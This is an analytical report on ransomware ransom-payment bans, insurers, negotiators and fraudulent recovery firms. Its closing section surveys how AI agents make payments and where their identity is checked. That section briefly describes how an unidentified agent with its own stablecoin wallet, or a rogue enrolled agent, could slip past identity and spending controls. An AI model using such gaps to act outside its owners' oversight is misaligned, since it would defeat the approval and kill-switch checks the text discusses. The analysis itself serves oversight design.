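In February 2024 the ALPHV gang locked the systems of Change Healthcare, an American company that passes claims between doctors, pharmacies and insurers. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid $22 million in bitcoin. Andrew Witty, UnitedHealth's chief executive, told a Senate committee that he had decided to pay to protect patients' data. The affiliate who had broken in then complained that ALPHV's core team had kept all the money, and in April another group, RansomHub, demanded a second payment for the same data. UnitedHealth still had to rebuild much of Change's network.

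The British Library and Medibank refused to pay ransoms. The costs below come from UnitedHealth's and Medibank's accounts and, for the library, from an estimate the Financial Times reported in January 2024.

| | Change Healthcare, 2024 | British Library, 2023 | Medibank, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | Locked systems, stolen data | Locked and wrecked systems, stolen data | Stolen data only |
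| Ransom | Paid $22 million | Refused about £600,000 | Refused a reported A$15 million |
| Stolen data | Second group demanded money for it | Published | Published |
| Cost to the victim | About $3.1 billion in 2024 | £6 million to £7 million expected | A$46.4 million in the first financial year |
| Recovery | Main claims service back after about nine months | Catalogue searchable after 11 weeks, other services missing for over a year | Services largely kept running |

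These cases show why victims are tempted to pay, but the three organisations and the attacks on them were too different to show that refusing is cheaper. The ransom was less than 1 per cent of what the attack cost UnitedHealth, so paying would have saved money if it had shortened the disruption by even a few days. A decryption key would have helped the library less. According to its own review, the attackers had destroyed some servers, and some of its older software would not run on new ones. Medibank's systems weren't locked, so it could have bought only a promise to delete the data.

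The Conti gang locked the systems of Ireland's health service in May 2021. The government refused to pay, and six days later the gang handed over the key for free. According to PwC's review, the service still needed until September to decrypt all its servers and restore almost all its applications, but recovery would very probably have taken considerably longer without the key. A key can therefore be valuable to a victim with poor backups, but it doesn't restore a hospital's systems in a day or two.

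Surveys also suggest that payers often get less than they hoped for. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* found that only 10 per cent of organisations that paid recovered more than 90 per cent of their data, and most recovered less than half. It also found that 69 per cent of payers had been attacked more than once. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't show whether the later attacks followed the payment or how often organisations that refused to pay were attacked again.

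Victims increasingly have an alternative to paying. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the UK 2026* (2026), 78 per cent of British organisations used backups to recover locked data, up from 39 per cent a year earlier. The share that paid and got data back fell from 54 to 18 per cent. Recovery cost organisations $1.49 million on average, excluding any ransom, and most of the recovery work is necessary whether or not the victim pays.

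### Hospitals and utilities

The strongest objection to a ban is that people may die while a hospital that isn't allowed to pay tries to recover. After the Synnovis attack in 2024, King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood test result was a contributing factor. Veeam cites research that found mortality rose by 35 to 41 per cent when ransomware hit hospitals. If three patients in 100 would normally have died, about four would die with a rise of that size.

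This research compares hospitals under attack with hospitals working normally, so it shows how dangerous attacks are but not how many of the deaths a ransom would have prevented. The danger is probably greatest in the first days, when ambulances are diverted and staff can't see test results, and the Irish case suggests that a decryption key makes little difference that early. Paying could save more lives later, if a hospital without usable backups would otherwise work on paper for months. The objection is serious for that hospital, but much weaker for one that can restore its own systems.

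Both kinds of ban face this objection, but a targeted ban faces it most directly because it binds the organisations whose failure would do most harm. The problem could also grow, because gangs may go back to locking systems to regain leverage as payments for stolen data decline, according to Coveware's analysis in SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Groups May Pivot Back to Encryption as Data Theft Tactics Falter*. More attacks would then stop hospitals from working.

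### Punishing the victim

James Neilson of OPSWAT told Infosecurity Magazine that the British ban risks "criminalizing victims, who are often desperate when they pay", or leaving those who obey with long and costly disruption. The usual reply is that each ransom helps pay for the next attack, and that the law often stops people from protecting themselves at others' expense. But a victim who refuses to pay bears nearly all the cost, while the benefits are spread across future victims around the world. A government that forces one company to make that sacrifice for everyone else has a good reason to share the cost.

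This objection is weakest for public bodies, since taxpayers fund both their ransoms and their recovery. It is stronger for a private water company, and strongest under an economy-wide ban, which would cover many businesses with no public role or public funding. The choice of penalty also matters, because a fine on a hospital takes money from patient care. This may be why some respondents to the British consultation preferred to penalise senior managers.

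### Small firms without backups

Many small businesses would close if they couldn't trade for a long period, according to *Roadmap to Potential Prohibition of Ransomware Payments* (Daniel, Davis and colleagues, 2024), a memo by the leaders of the Ransomware Task Force. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), only one in three smaller organisations stopped an attack before the intruders locked their data. A small accountancy firm with no copies of its clients' records might have no way to get them back without paying.

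Better backups remove much of this objection in the long run, but they don't help a firm that doesn't have them yet. A small firm may be unable to afford a large ransom, and if it pays, it still has to clean up its network. Still, a ban would close some small firms that could have survived by paying.

This is mainly an argument against an economy-wide ban, since a targeted ban leaves most small companies free to pay. But it would also apply to a targeted ban that included suppliers, many of which are small. Schools and small councils also have little money for security, and participants in the RUSI workshop that MacColl and colleagues describe were particularly worried about them. They are unlikely to go bankrupt, but a school could still lose its records and be unable to afford to rebuild its systems.

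### Attacks that move elsewhere

A targeted ban will push attacks onto other victims only if gangs notice whom it covers. So critics who expect gangs to ignore the ban can't also expect it to shift many attacks to those victims.

Verona Johnstone-Hulse of the security company NCC Group suggested that attacks could move to manufacturers and smaller businesses, according to TechInformed. There is little evidence of a large shift. Daniel and colleagues report that attacks have not clearly fallen on governments that banned themselves from paying. If those attacks haven't fallen, the bans can't have moved many attacks to other victims.

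Gangs that shift to targets outside the ban could still hurt the organisations it is meant to protect. Adam Blake of the security company ThreatSpike told TechInformed that schools and hospitals rely on outside IT providers. If a ban leaves those providers out, a gang could shut down a hospital by locking its provider's systems, and the provider would still be allowed to pay.

An economy-wide ban might push attacks abroad, though it wouldn't push them from one domestic organisation to another. Some consultation respondents warned that if the ban exempted individuals, gangs might demand money from executives personally. Gangs can also make money in other ways. Chris Atkinson of PA Consulting mentions fraud and theft in ITPro's *Ransomware payments are banned in the public sector*, and Crystal Morin of Sysdig says gangs could sell stolen government data.

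### Payments that go underground

Bans make payments harder to detect. Kev Breen of the security company Immersive told TechInformed that a victim who could recover quickly only by paying might pay without reporting it. Mark Jones, a lawyer, said that Italian law already bans payments, and cited a survey in which 43 per cent of companies there admitted paying. The figure presumably covers only companies that had suffered an attack. It is higher than the recent payment rates reported by Chainalysis and Coveware, so either the survey overstates payment or the Italian ban has little effect.

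Under a payment ban, police could lose reports that victims now make voluntarily. Incident responders at the RUSI workshop said that almost all their clients agreed to report attacks, though MacColl and colleagues caution that firms willing to attend such an event may be unusually keen on reporting. Even so, a client who planned to pay despite a ban would have good reason to stop calling the police, and the FBI told Congress that a gang could threaten to expose the payment.

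The best reply is that a law can require victims to report attacks separately from payments, so that police still learn about an attack even if the victim hides the ransom. Under a targeted ban, most hidden payments would probably come from private infrastructure operators, perhaps through foreign subsidiaries. Public bodies would find it harder to hide a large unexplained transfer because they have auditors and publish accounts. Under an economy-wide ban, every company that pays would have a reason to hide the payment, and police could lose far more information.

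### Why an emergency exemption weakens the ban

In reply to the hospital objection, several consultation respondents asked for an exemption that would let victims pay when lives are at risk. Some wanted to require high-level approval and proof that the victim had no other way to recover. In December 2025 Jarvis said the government was looking carefully at "national security exemptions", according to Infosecurity Magazine. A year later the Cabinet Office promised an "outright ban" for infrastructure operators, and it isn't clear whether any exemptions have survived.

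An exemption for emergencies could make attacks on hospitals profitable again. In the earlier example, the ransom is $200,000 and an attack costs the gang $10,000. With a ban that stops 90 per cent of payments, an attack on a hospital brings in $6,000 on average, so the gang loses money. But if hospitals may pay in an emergency, and do so 80 per cent of the time, the average rises to about $10,600 even if only three attacks in 100 cause an emergency.

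Gangs can also make emergencies more likely. Suppose a gang that locks whatever systems it finds causes an emergency in 2 per cent of attacks. It earns about $9,100 on average and loses money. If it spends another $5,000 finding the systems that run intensive care and destroying their backups, it might cause an emergency in 20 per cent of attacks. Its average income would then be $36,800 and its profit $21,800. The exemption therefore rewards the kind of damage that the ban was meant to discourage.

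A test based on technical facts has the same weakness. In SC Media UK's *A Ransom Payment Ban Is Coming, But How Realistic Is It?*, Chris Taylor of NormCyber argues that if a victim may pay only when it has lost its backups, attackers have more reason to corrupt the backups. An exemption also weakens the victim's position in negotiations. A hospital under a strict ban can truthfully tell the gang that it isn't allowed to pay, but MacColl and colleagues report the concern that, with an exemption, the gang could insist that the hospital qualifies.

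Leaving the exemption out of the law doesn't entirely solve the problem. If patients were dying, ministers would have to decide whether to enforce the ban, and letting one hospital pay, even quietly, would create an exemption that gangs could learn about. Keeping an exemption's conditions secret would have a similar result, since gangs could work them out from a few cases, and hospitals would have trouble planning.

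An exemption does less damage if the gang can't keep the money. A government could allow an emergency payment only if the police were involved from the start and could try to trace and seize it. If the police recovered 85 per cent, as the FBI did with Colonial Pipeline's bitcoin, the gang's average income in the 20 per cent example would fall from $36,800 to $9,600, less than the $15,000 cost of the attack. But Colonial's recovery was exceptional, and a gang that moved its money quickly would still profit.

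### Waivers and phased starts

Under a waiver, the victim has to ask a minister or official for permission to pay. The decision is less predictable than a fixed exemption, so gangs can't count on being paid. But waiting for a decision takes time, and Daniel and colleagues expect few victims to apply, because most want to resolve the problem quickly and quietly. They also expect pressure for more exceptions to grow as governments see services fail.

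Britain's abandoned approval step shows some of the practical difficulties. The Home Office planned a round-the-clock unit, at an estimated £17.3 million a year, that would aim to give victims a first response within 72 hours. Some workshop participants thought this was too slow. Others doubted that the unit could meet that target in busy periods, and several disliked the idea of officials deciding whether a company survived. A minister deciding whether a hospital could pay would have even less time, and would depend on the hospital's own account of whether it could recover.

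Delay has one advantage, since MacColl and colleagues cite research suggesting that victims who take longer to decide are less likely to pay. That helps when a manufacturer is panicking, but it is a poor reason to make an intensive care unit wait.

An alternative is to phase in the ban, which gives organisations time to prepare. Daniel and colleagues suggest that a ban could start with public bodies, after several years of preparation, and extend to private companies later. Some of the preparatory steps they list would discourage payment without forbidding it, such as ending tax deductions for ransoms and requiring victims to analyse the costs and benefits before paying.

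A ban with a fixed start date and a practical test would be harder to postpone than Australia's was. For example, the government could require each hospital trust to rebuild its patient records from offline copies in a drill, and publish the number that succeed. This would show ministers how many hospitals the ban would endanger, and before it began they could fund the trusts that failed.

### Paying for recovery

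A recovery fund is the best of the proposed reliefs for deterrence because it helps the victim without giving the gang anything. If a gang causes more damage, the government spends more but the gang earns nothing extra. Daniel and colleagues recommend a Ransomware Response Fund, and some workshop participants considered better support an essential condition for the ban. MacColl and colleagues describe the existing British help with response and costs as very limited, even for public bodies.

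The sums needn't be enormous. An amount equal to Britain's £90 million (about $117 million) for smaller businesses would pay for about 78 recoveries at the average British recovery cost reported by Sophos. But one very large attack could exhaust it. UnitedHealth advanced more than $6 billion to doctors and other providers whose income stopped when Change Healthcare's systems went down.

A fund could also make organisations careless about backups if they expect the government to pay for their recovery. Dey and Lahiri's proposal to compensate each firm only once would limit this. The government could also refuse full compensation to organisations that ignored basic security standards, but it would need to set those standards first.

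A hospital under attack needs skilled people at once, and money can't produce them overnight. RUSI's *To Fight Ransomware, Turn to Incident Response Professionals* (2026) argues that Britain needs accredited incident responders who can work with government agencies and move as fast as the criminals. Such responders would probably help a hospital more in the first week of an attack than permission to pay would.

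### Leniency for victims who report

Protecting victims who report is meant to address the worry that they will hide payments. Full immunity for anyone who reports paying would reduce the ban to a reporting requirement, but a reduced fine can keep most of the deterrent. Suppose the fine is £1 million and the authorities discover one illegal payment in four, so a victim who hides a payment faces an expected fine of £250,000. If the law cut the fine to £200,000 for anyone who reported within a day, a victim who had paid would do better to report. The expected fine for paying would fall by only a fifth, and the police would get the wallet address while it might still be possible to recover the money.

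A company would also count the cost of bad publicity and lawsuits, so the reduced fine would have to be lower than this, or the law would have to keep the report confidential. The offer depends, too, on a real chance of getting caught. If the authorities discovered only one payment in 50, the expected fine for staying silent would be £20,000, and the reduced fine would have to be smaller than that. Penalties that small would deter few companies facing millions in losses.

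## Insurers, ransom negotiators and exchanges

Governments can also put duties on the firms that help victims pay. Most victims face a ransom demand rarely, if ever, whereas a negotiator may handle hundreds and has a business to lose by breaking the law. Each kind of firm sees a different part of the payment:

| Firm | What it can see | How a rule can reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurer | The demand, the victim's losses and the sum paid | Insurance regulation and conditions in the policy |
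| Law firm | Nearly everything, because it often runs the response | Professional rules, though legal privilege hides much of the work |
| Negotiator or recovery firm | The ransom note, the gang's messages and its wallet address | Sanctions and fraud law |
| Crypto exchange or payment firm | The sum and the receiving wallet | Registration and duties to report suspicious transactions |
| Bank | A transfer to an exchange or response firm | Money-laundering rules |

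### How an insured claim works

A company with cyber insurance usually responds to a ransomware attack by first calling a hotline. *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023), a RUSI paper, describes what happens next, mainly from interviews with insurers, brokers, lawyers and incident responders in 2021 and 2022. An outside law firm or claims handler typically answers the call, judges how serious the attack is and recommends firms from the insurer's panel, a list of lawyers, investigators and negotiators the insurer has approved in advance. A lawyer then usually leads the response, partly out of habit from the years when insurers worried most about lawsuits over stolen data.

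The investigators look for ways to recover without paying. They check the backups and look for a decryption key for that type of ransomware, either published by researchers or held by the police. If the policy covers lost income, the furniture maker can afford to wait while they do this. If they find nothing, a negotiator contacts the gang.

Before paying a ransom, a payment firm compares the gang's methods and wallet with what it knows about sanctioned criminals. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, published a checklist for this in December 2021. But the firm often can't identify the gang. A reinsurance executive told researchers that people then tend to assume the gang isn't sanctioned, and the claim goes ahead. A former insurance executive said insurers feared being sued by a customer for refusing a claim more than they feared reimbursing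 any single ransom.

Many policies require the insurer's written consent before the victim pays, while others require only that the payment be necessary, reasonable and legal. Insurers say they agree to payment only as a "last resort", but policies seldom define the term. One American broker had never seen an insurer object once a victim had decided to pay. But some insurers withhold consent until the negotiator has brought the price down, and LockBit complained in a ransom note about "sneaky" insurers who disrupted negotiations in this way.

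The furniture maker, or a payment firm acting for it, usually buys the cryptocurrency and sends it to the gang. The insurer then reimburses the company up to the policy's limit, minus the excess, the part of a loss that the customer bears. Insurers can't reimburse a payment if they suspect the recipient is under sanctions, so a company that pays before getting the insurer's consent may have to bear the whole cost.

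### Does insurance encourage payment?

Critics say that insurers would rather reimburse a ransom than a long shutdown, and that insurance lets small firms pay ransoms they could not otherwise afford. This is a form of moral hazard, the tendency to be less careful about costs that someone else will bear.

Whether insurance has this effect depends on what else the policy covers. Suppose the furniture maker would lose $1 million by refusing, the ransom is $200,000 and the excess is $50,000. Without insurance, the company saves $800,000 by paying, assuming that payment ends the disruption. If its policy covers both ransoms and lost income in full, it bears $50,000 either way, and the saving goes to the insurer. But if the policy reimburses no more than $500,000 of lost income, refusing costs the company at least $500,000, so it has a strong reason to pay. When the ransom is larger than the cost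 of a shutdown, the insurer is better off if the victim refuses. Underwriters told MacColl and colleagues that ransoms this large had become common among medium-sized victims as demands rose.

The researchers found "no compelling evidence" that insured victims are much more likely to pay. Almost all interviewees, including some who thought insurance had fuelled ransomware, said insurers don't advise victims on whether to pay. The best-known counterexample is Lake City, Florida, whose spokesperson said in 2019 that the insurer had made the decision for the city. A person directly involved told the researchers that the spokesperson was mistaken, because the insurer hadn't attended any decision-making meeting and the advice had come from an outside lawyer. That lawyer may still have known what the insurer preferred. The researchers accept that insurers' preferences could influence the advice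 panel firms give, since insurers choose the firms and can stop sending them work.

Many of these interviewees work in insurance or incident response and had a reason to defend insurance. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre commissioned the report, according to The Record, so the funding did not come from the industry. The researchers also don't rule out that insurance encouraged more payments in earlier years. A director of a recovery firm told them that companies had once paid when they had other options. *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* (Cartwright, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) found that opinions on insurance's effect were divided. It explained the division with a model in which the effect depends on how badly the attack disrupts the business and whether the gang has stolen sensitive data.

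Later figures fit the RUSI finding. The American insurer Coalition (2026) says that a record 86 per cent of businesses in its claims data refused to pay in 2025, even though initial demands rose 47 per cent. MSSP Alert's *Ransom Demands are Up, but Payouts are Down, Coalition Finds* reports that 44 per cent of Coalition's policyholders paid in 2024 and 14 per cent in 2025.

Sophos's 2026 survey found that 48 per cent of victims whose data was encrypted paid, and that attackers encrypted data in 56 per cent of attacks. So at least 27 per cent of all the victims surveyed paid, about twice Coalition's rate. Insurance may not explain the difference. Insurers ask about security before they sell a policy, so their customers may have better backups than other companies. Coalition also sells insurance, so it benefits from figures that make insurance look good. The fall from 44 to 14 per cent is too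 steep for insurance alone to explain, and payment rates fell among victims generally in the same period. But if insurance strongly encouraged payment, Coalition's rate should be higher than the survey's.

Insurance probably has more effect on the size of ransoms. Once inside a network, some gangs look for the victim's policy. A training manual leaked from the Conti gang in 2021 told affiliates to search for files with words such as "insurance" and "underwriting". According to MacColl and colleagues, the security company NCC Group studied more than 700 negotiations and found that a stolen policy severely limited the negotiator's options. A gang that knows a small firm is insured for $1 million won't believe that the firm can raise only $100,000. Firms can easily reduce this problem, though not eliminate it, by keeping the policy off their networks.

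The evidence is weaker for the related claim that gangs choose victims because they are insured. Criminals who sell access to networks usually advertise the victim's country, industry and revenue, and seldom mention insurance.

### What insurers say about bans

Insurers have generally opposed outright bans. In 2021 the Association of British Insurers defended covering ransoms, arguing that victims without cover could face financial ruin. The Geneva Association, an insurers' research body, warned against bans in 2022. But Mario Greco, chief executive of the insurer Zurich, told the Financial Times in December 2022 that curbing ransom payments would lead to fewer attacks.

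The views insurers gave the British government in 2025 are harder to identify, because the Home Office's summary combines them with those of banks and membership organisations, and RUSI's workshop report doesn't attribute views by name.

A ban could either raise or lower insurers' losses. If it stopped the furniture maker from paying, an insurer that had covered the company in full would lose $950,000 instead of $150,000. An insurer would save money if the ransom would have cost more than the shutdown. A ban would also give insurers a clear legal reason to refuse a claim, which would ease their fear of being sued by customers. Insurers could adjust their premiums over time, so their largest losses would probably come in the first years, on policies priced before the ban.

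Insurers' main argument, that some victims would be ruined, doesn't depend on that interest, since the Ransomware Task Force's leaders make the same point about small firms. But it is at least as good an argument for covering lost income and recovery costs as for covering ransoms. Insurers also argue that cover gives small firms access to experts who help them avoid paying. This is plausible, and some insurers do work this way. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Cowbell's response teams assess what data the gang has taken before anyone considers paying. If none of it is sensitive, there may be little reason to pay. A ban on payments wouldn't stop insurers from offering this service.

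MacColl and colleagues recommend that insurance policies cover a ransom only if the victim has checked for sanctions, told the police and shown in writing that it has exhausted the alternatives. They want regulators to impose a duty to notify the authorities before paying if insurers won't add one to their policies. They don't support a ban on ransom payments or on insuring them.

### France's two middle courses

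France has had two restrictions on ransom insurance, neither of which banned ransom payments. In May 2021 the insurer AXA stopped reimbursing ransoms under new French cyber policies, after officials at a Senate hearing criticised such reimbursement. Existing customers kept their cover, and new policies still paid for response and recovery. AXA said the suspension would last until the authorities clarified what insurers could do.

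One insurer acting alone could have little effect, because its customers could buy ransom cover elsewhere. MacColl and colleagues describe the same problem in the years before 2021, when insurers that demanded better security lost business to competitors that didn't. A rule for all insurers would avoid this, although companies could still pay ransoms with their own money.

The French parliament then set a condition for every insurer. A January 2023 law, in force since that April, allows insurers to compensate a business for losses from a cyber attack only if the business files a complaint with the authorities within 72 hours of learning about the attack. The government's first draft covered only the reimbursement of ransoms, but the final version covers every insured loss from an attack, whether or not the victim pays a ransom. Parliament also accepted that insurers could cover ransoms, which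 gave them the clarification AXA had wanted.

A victim who misses the deadline can lose the entire claim, which may be much larger than any fine. Australia's maximum penalty for not reporting a payment is A$19,800, whereas a French manufacturer with €500,000 of insured losses would lose coverage for all of them if it waited until the fourth day to file a complaint. The insurer also has a financial reason to check the date of the complaint, so the government doesn't have to inspect every company.

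However, the condition does not affect uninsured victims. In Britain in 2023, only 30 per cent of businesses had any cyber cover and 7 per cent had a dedicated policy, according to a government survey that MacColl and colleagues cite. A similar British rule would miss most companies, especially small firms, which are less likely to have insurance. French officials don't appear to have published figures on how many more victims now file complaints.

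### Paying through a recovery firm

A victim can also pay a ransom through a recovery firm, sometimes without knowing it. On 25 November 2026 American prosecutors announced wire fraud charges against Juan Ricardo Palacio Escobar, co-founder of a Florida company that claimed to unlock files with its own technology. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Colombian National Indicted in Scheme to Defraud Victims of Ransomware Attacks* (2026), he secretly bought the keys from the gangs, charged his customers more and kept the difference. The charges are unproven.

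KrebsOnSecurity's *CTO of 'RansomwareHelp' Indicted for Wire Fraud* (2026) identifies the company as RansomwareHelp and describes the FBI's undercover operation, in which agents posed as both the victim and the gang. The supposed victim sent the company a fake ransom note and said it didn't want to pay. Palacio then allegedly asked the supposed gang for its lowest price, agreed to pay about $6,000 in bitcoin, and charged the victim $16,010 for the diagnosis and recovery.

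KrebsOnSecurity also reports an earlier case, described by Paul Ihme of the security firm Soteria. In 2024 RansomwareHelp quoted a small accounting firm $438,880 to recover files locked by LockBit, and insisted on remote access to the firm's network. Gangs usually leave a ransom note on every locked machine, but Ihme's team found only one copy, in a backup. Ihme believes RansomwareHelp deleted the others so that the client couldn't contact the gang. His team used the surviving note to get into LockBit's chat and found that someone had been negotiating there for days. The accounting firm eventually paid LockBit through another company, for about half of RansomwareHelp's quote.

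A second Florida case bears more directly on bans on ransom payments by public bodies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Known Cybersecurity Expert and Owner of Florida Ransomware Remediation Company Charged* (2026) alleges that Zohar Pinhasi, who runs MonsterCloud, charged clients more than $19 million while secretly paying gangs more than $8 million. In one case he allegedly paid $8,200 and charged $150,000. He has pleaded not guilty, according to ProPublica's *Cybersecurity CEO Indicted for Allegedly Scamming Millions From Ransomware Victims*. MonsterCloud was particularly popular with local police agencies, several of which told ProPublica in 2019 that they chose it because they believed it would never pay a ransom.

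A police department in that position could unknowingly break a payment ban. Its accounts would show a fee for data recovery, and its bank would see an ordinary transfer to a Florida company. A ban might increase demand for such firms. A council that can't legally pay and has no backups would have good reason to hire a firm that promised a technical solution, and not to ask how it worked.

The law could close part of this gap by making it illegal for anyone to pay on behalf of a victim the ban covers, and by requiring recovery firms to tell clients in writing how they obtained a key. Prosecutors in the Florida cases had to rely on the alleged lies to customers, since American law generally allows the payments themselves. Undercover tests like the FBI's would help enforce such a rule, and they cost little because the investigators receive the ransom. Clients could also be more suspicious of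 firms that promise to recover everything from any attack, since such firms are almost certainly lying. Researchers only sometimes find flaws in ransomware that let them unlock files without the gang's key.

### Relying on firms that can see the payment

A ban or reporting duty is easier to enforce if the government can supervise the few firms that handle many of the payments. Insurers have concentrated their work in a handful of response firms, which had handled at least several thousand ransomware incidents by 2023. Supervising those firms would be much easier than monitoring the 316,000 organisations that the proposed American reporting rule would cover. The firms also see the wallet address before a ransom is paid.

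MacColl and colleagues suggest licensing firms that make cryptocurrency payments for victims. As a first step, they want Britain to make these firms register as money service businesses, as some already do in the United States, which would oblige them to report suspicious transactions. Under a licensing scheme, the government could also revoke the licence of a firm that ignored a ban.

But the firms have to be honest. In July 2026 an American court sentenced Angelo Martino, a ransom negotiator, to 70 months in prison for conspiring with the ALPHV (BlackCat) gang. He had represented five victims while helping the gang, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Land O’Lakes Man Working as a Ransomware Negotiator Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*. The gang paid him for confidential information about his employer's clients and their negotiating strategy, which helped it get the largest possible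 ransoms, according to KrebsOnSecurity. At least one firm reportedly paid its negotiators a percentage of the ransom, which creates a milder conflict of interest even when no one commits a crime. A licence could forbid such fees and require firms to keep the full record of each negotiation for inspection.

Even honest, licensed firms can't report payments that never pass through them. A company that already owns bitcoin can pay a gang directly from its own wallet, without an insurer, negotiator, bank or exchange. The transfer would appear on bitcoin's public ledger as a sum moving between two addresses, but investigators would have to work out that it was a ransom.

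## How AI agents pay and are paid, and where their identity is checked

Whether a supervised firm can stop a payment to or from an AI agent depends on how the agent holds its money. In late 2026, agents use three main routes. A person can let an agent use their card or bank account, a business can enrol an agent in a scheme for payments between machines, or an agent can pay from a crypto wallet in stablecoins, which are tokens meant to hold the value of a currency, usually the dollar. In the first two cases, a firm has checked the identity of a person or company behind the agent. An agent with its own wallet may have no such person or company behind it.

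### A card or account lent by a person

Most payments AI agents make with a person's card look like ordinary online shopping. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which presents research the company paid for, gives booking a flight and managing a subscription as examples. The amounts are similar to what people spend themselves, and existing card networks can handle the payments.

In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) recommend dividing an AI agent's payment into planning, checking and settlement. Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy the next book on some subject, at the best price, when it comes out. In planning, the agent searches the shops and proposes a purchase. Its choice may vary between runs because language models don't always give the same answer. In checking, conventional software compares the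 proposal with the customer's limits and runs the usual fraud and sanctions checks. In settlement, the payment system moves the money without reconsidering the decision.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses digitally signed mandates that record who authorised the agent, what it may buy and how much it may spend. The payment company Stripe lets an agent use a customer's approved payment method without seeing the card details. Visa and Mastercard are building systems that register agents and give them digital signatures, so that shops and banks can tell these agents from malicious bots.

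An unregistered agent would fail the check in any of these systems that required registration. Elsewhere, the bank can identify the customer, because it checked who they were when it opened the account, but it may not know that software placed the order. Some large American banks have responded by blocking outside agents. Receiving money by card is harder for an unidentified agent, because a payment firm normally checks the business behind a seller before letting it accept cards.

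Knowing whom an agent acts for doesn't settle who pays for its mistakes. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that under most payment rules, each payment should trace back to an instruction from the account holder or their legal agent. The customer who asked for the book gave a general instruction weeks before the purchase and never saw the final price. If the agent buys the wrong thing, Visa suggests that the customer, the platform running the agent, the company that built the model or the merchant might be responsible, and says that existing law wasn't written for such cases.

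### Payments between machines

Some purchases are too small for an ordinary card payment. An agent researching a market might buy 20,000 database lookups at a twentieth of a cent each, or $10 in all. If each lookup also carried a fixed card fee, the fees would total far more than that.

Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines* (2026) describes a service for such purchases, which the company launched on 10 June 2026 with more than 30 partners, including Stripe, the crypto exchange Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare. The business approves the agent's plan and sets a spending limit, which it can fund from a card, a stablecoin wallet or a line of credit. A smart contract (a program on a blockchain) records the approval. The agent then pays suppliers with digital vouchers, which they submit in batches to receive ordinary money or stablecoins. The data company in the example would make one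 claim for $10.

Every agent in the scheme receives credentials, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Mastercard launches Agent Pay for AI with stablecoin support*, and software enforces the spending limit. An unidentified agent should therefore be unable to pay, because it would have no credentials or approved budget. A rogue agent that its owner had enrolled would still have valid credentials until someone withdrew them, so the spending limit would protect the business better than the identity check. A $500 limit, for example, would cap the business's losses through this route at $500.

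### Stablecoins from a wallet

Coinbase and Cloudflare developed x402, the best-known protocol for paying from a wallet. It is named after the web status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's engineers reserved in the 1990s but hardly anyone used. Hodge (2026) describes the sequence in *Who's Actually Paying*. An agent asks a website for something, such as a weather forecast, and the site replies with the 402 code and a price. The agent repeats its request with a signed authorisation to pay. A firm known as a facilitator verifies the authorisation, sends the payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee.

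Nobody in this sequence has to establish who owns the wallet. Public registries let owners declare which agents are theirs, but registration is voluntary and most owners don't do it, according to Hodge. No person approves individual payments, so there is no natural point to hold one for review. The payments are too small to trigger most controls based on value, but frequent enough that they would trigger almost any control based on the number of payments.

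An unidentified agent might therefore go unnoticed until it dealt with a firm that opens accounts for its customers, such as an exchange. If it could earn stablecoins and spend them directly on computing, it might never need an exchange.

Some companies could still intervene. Facilitators handle each payment before it settles, and USDC, a dollar stablecoin, accounts for 99.6 per cent of the value that Hodge traced. Most issuers can block later transfers of their tokens through their smart contracts, so the issuer of USDC could probably cut off a wallet across nearly the whole protocol. But someone would first have to tell it which wallet belonged to the agent.

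### How much agents really spend

Much of the activity on x402 isn't genuine trade. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that a filter built by the data firm Artemis classed 64 per cent of transactions between November 2025 and February 2026 as "gamed", and 90 per cent on the worst day. Much of this is wash trading, in which the same party is on both sides of a deal. Artemis keeps the filter's details secret so that people can't design transactions to evade it, so outsiders can't check it. Forkast puts genuine volume at $28,000 to $40,000 a day.

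Hodge works for TRM Labs, a different company, which traces cryptocurrency. He excluded wallets that paid themselves, large flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers:

| Estimate of x402 payments | Period | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visa, using Artemis data, without known wash trades and tests | May 2025 to April 2026 | $15.0 million |
| Hodge, before any exclusions | May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million |
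| Hodge, after the exclusions | May 2025 to September 2026 | $25.6 million |
| Hodge, payments that look like an AI agent's | May 2025 to September 2026 | $150,000 to $1.9 million |

The range in the last row is wide because an AI agent and an ordinary script leave the same record on a blockchain. Hodge's looser test counts any wallet whose payments average less than a dollar and vary in size. His stricter test also requires that the pattern last for months and that the wallet be listed in a public registry or have paid more than one seller. Hodge acknowledges that both tests would miss an agent that keeps buying the same service at the same price, so the true figure could be higher. TRM also benefits from the conclusion that these payments need more monitoring. Even so, his looser test suggests that agents account for less than a tenth of the genuine trade.

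The individual payments are small too, though perhaps larger than Visa suggests. It says they average a fraction of a cent, but its totals of $15.0 million across 109.6 million transactions imply an average of about 14 cents.

### What Know Your Agent would require

Know Your Agent adapts the identity checks that banks make before accepting a customer. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* summarises a proposal by Johnny Ayers, whose company, Socure, sells identity checks. He wants a system that establishes who and what an agent is, confirms what it may do, keeps someone accountable for its actions and continues to monitor it. In February 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, began work on agent standards that cover identity and authorisation.

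Davidovic and Tourpe wrote in the IMF note that regulators should "consider the implications" of a shift from Know Your Customer to Know Your Agent, in which financial bots would need verifiable identities linked to legal entities. PYMNTS also reported that the note calls for regulators to replace Know Your Customer, but Davidovic and Tourpe said they weren't prescribing policy, and their views aren't necessarily the IMF's.

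They advise firms more firmly to verify both the agent's identity and the authority its user has given it. For example, a travel company's booking agent could be genuine and still have no permission to spend a particular customer's money. They also recommend human approval for large payments and a way to interrupt an agent that misbehaves, though they warn that a badly designed kill switch could become a single point of failure.

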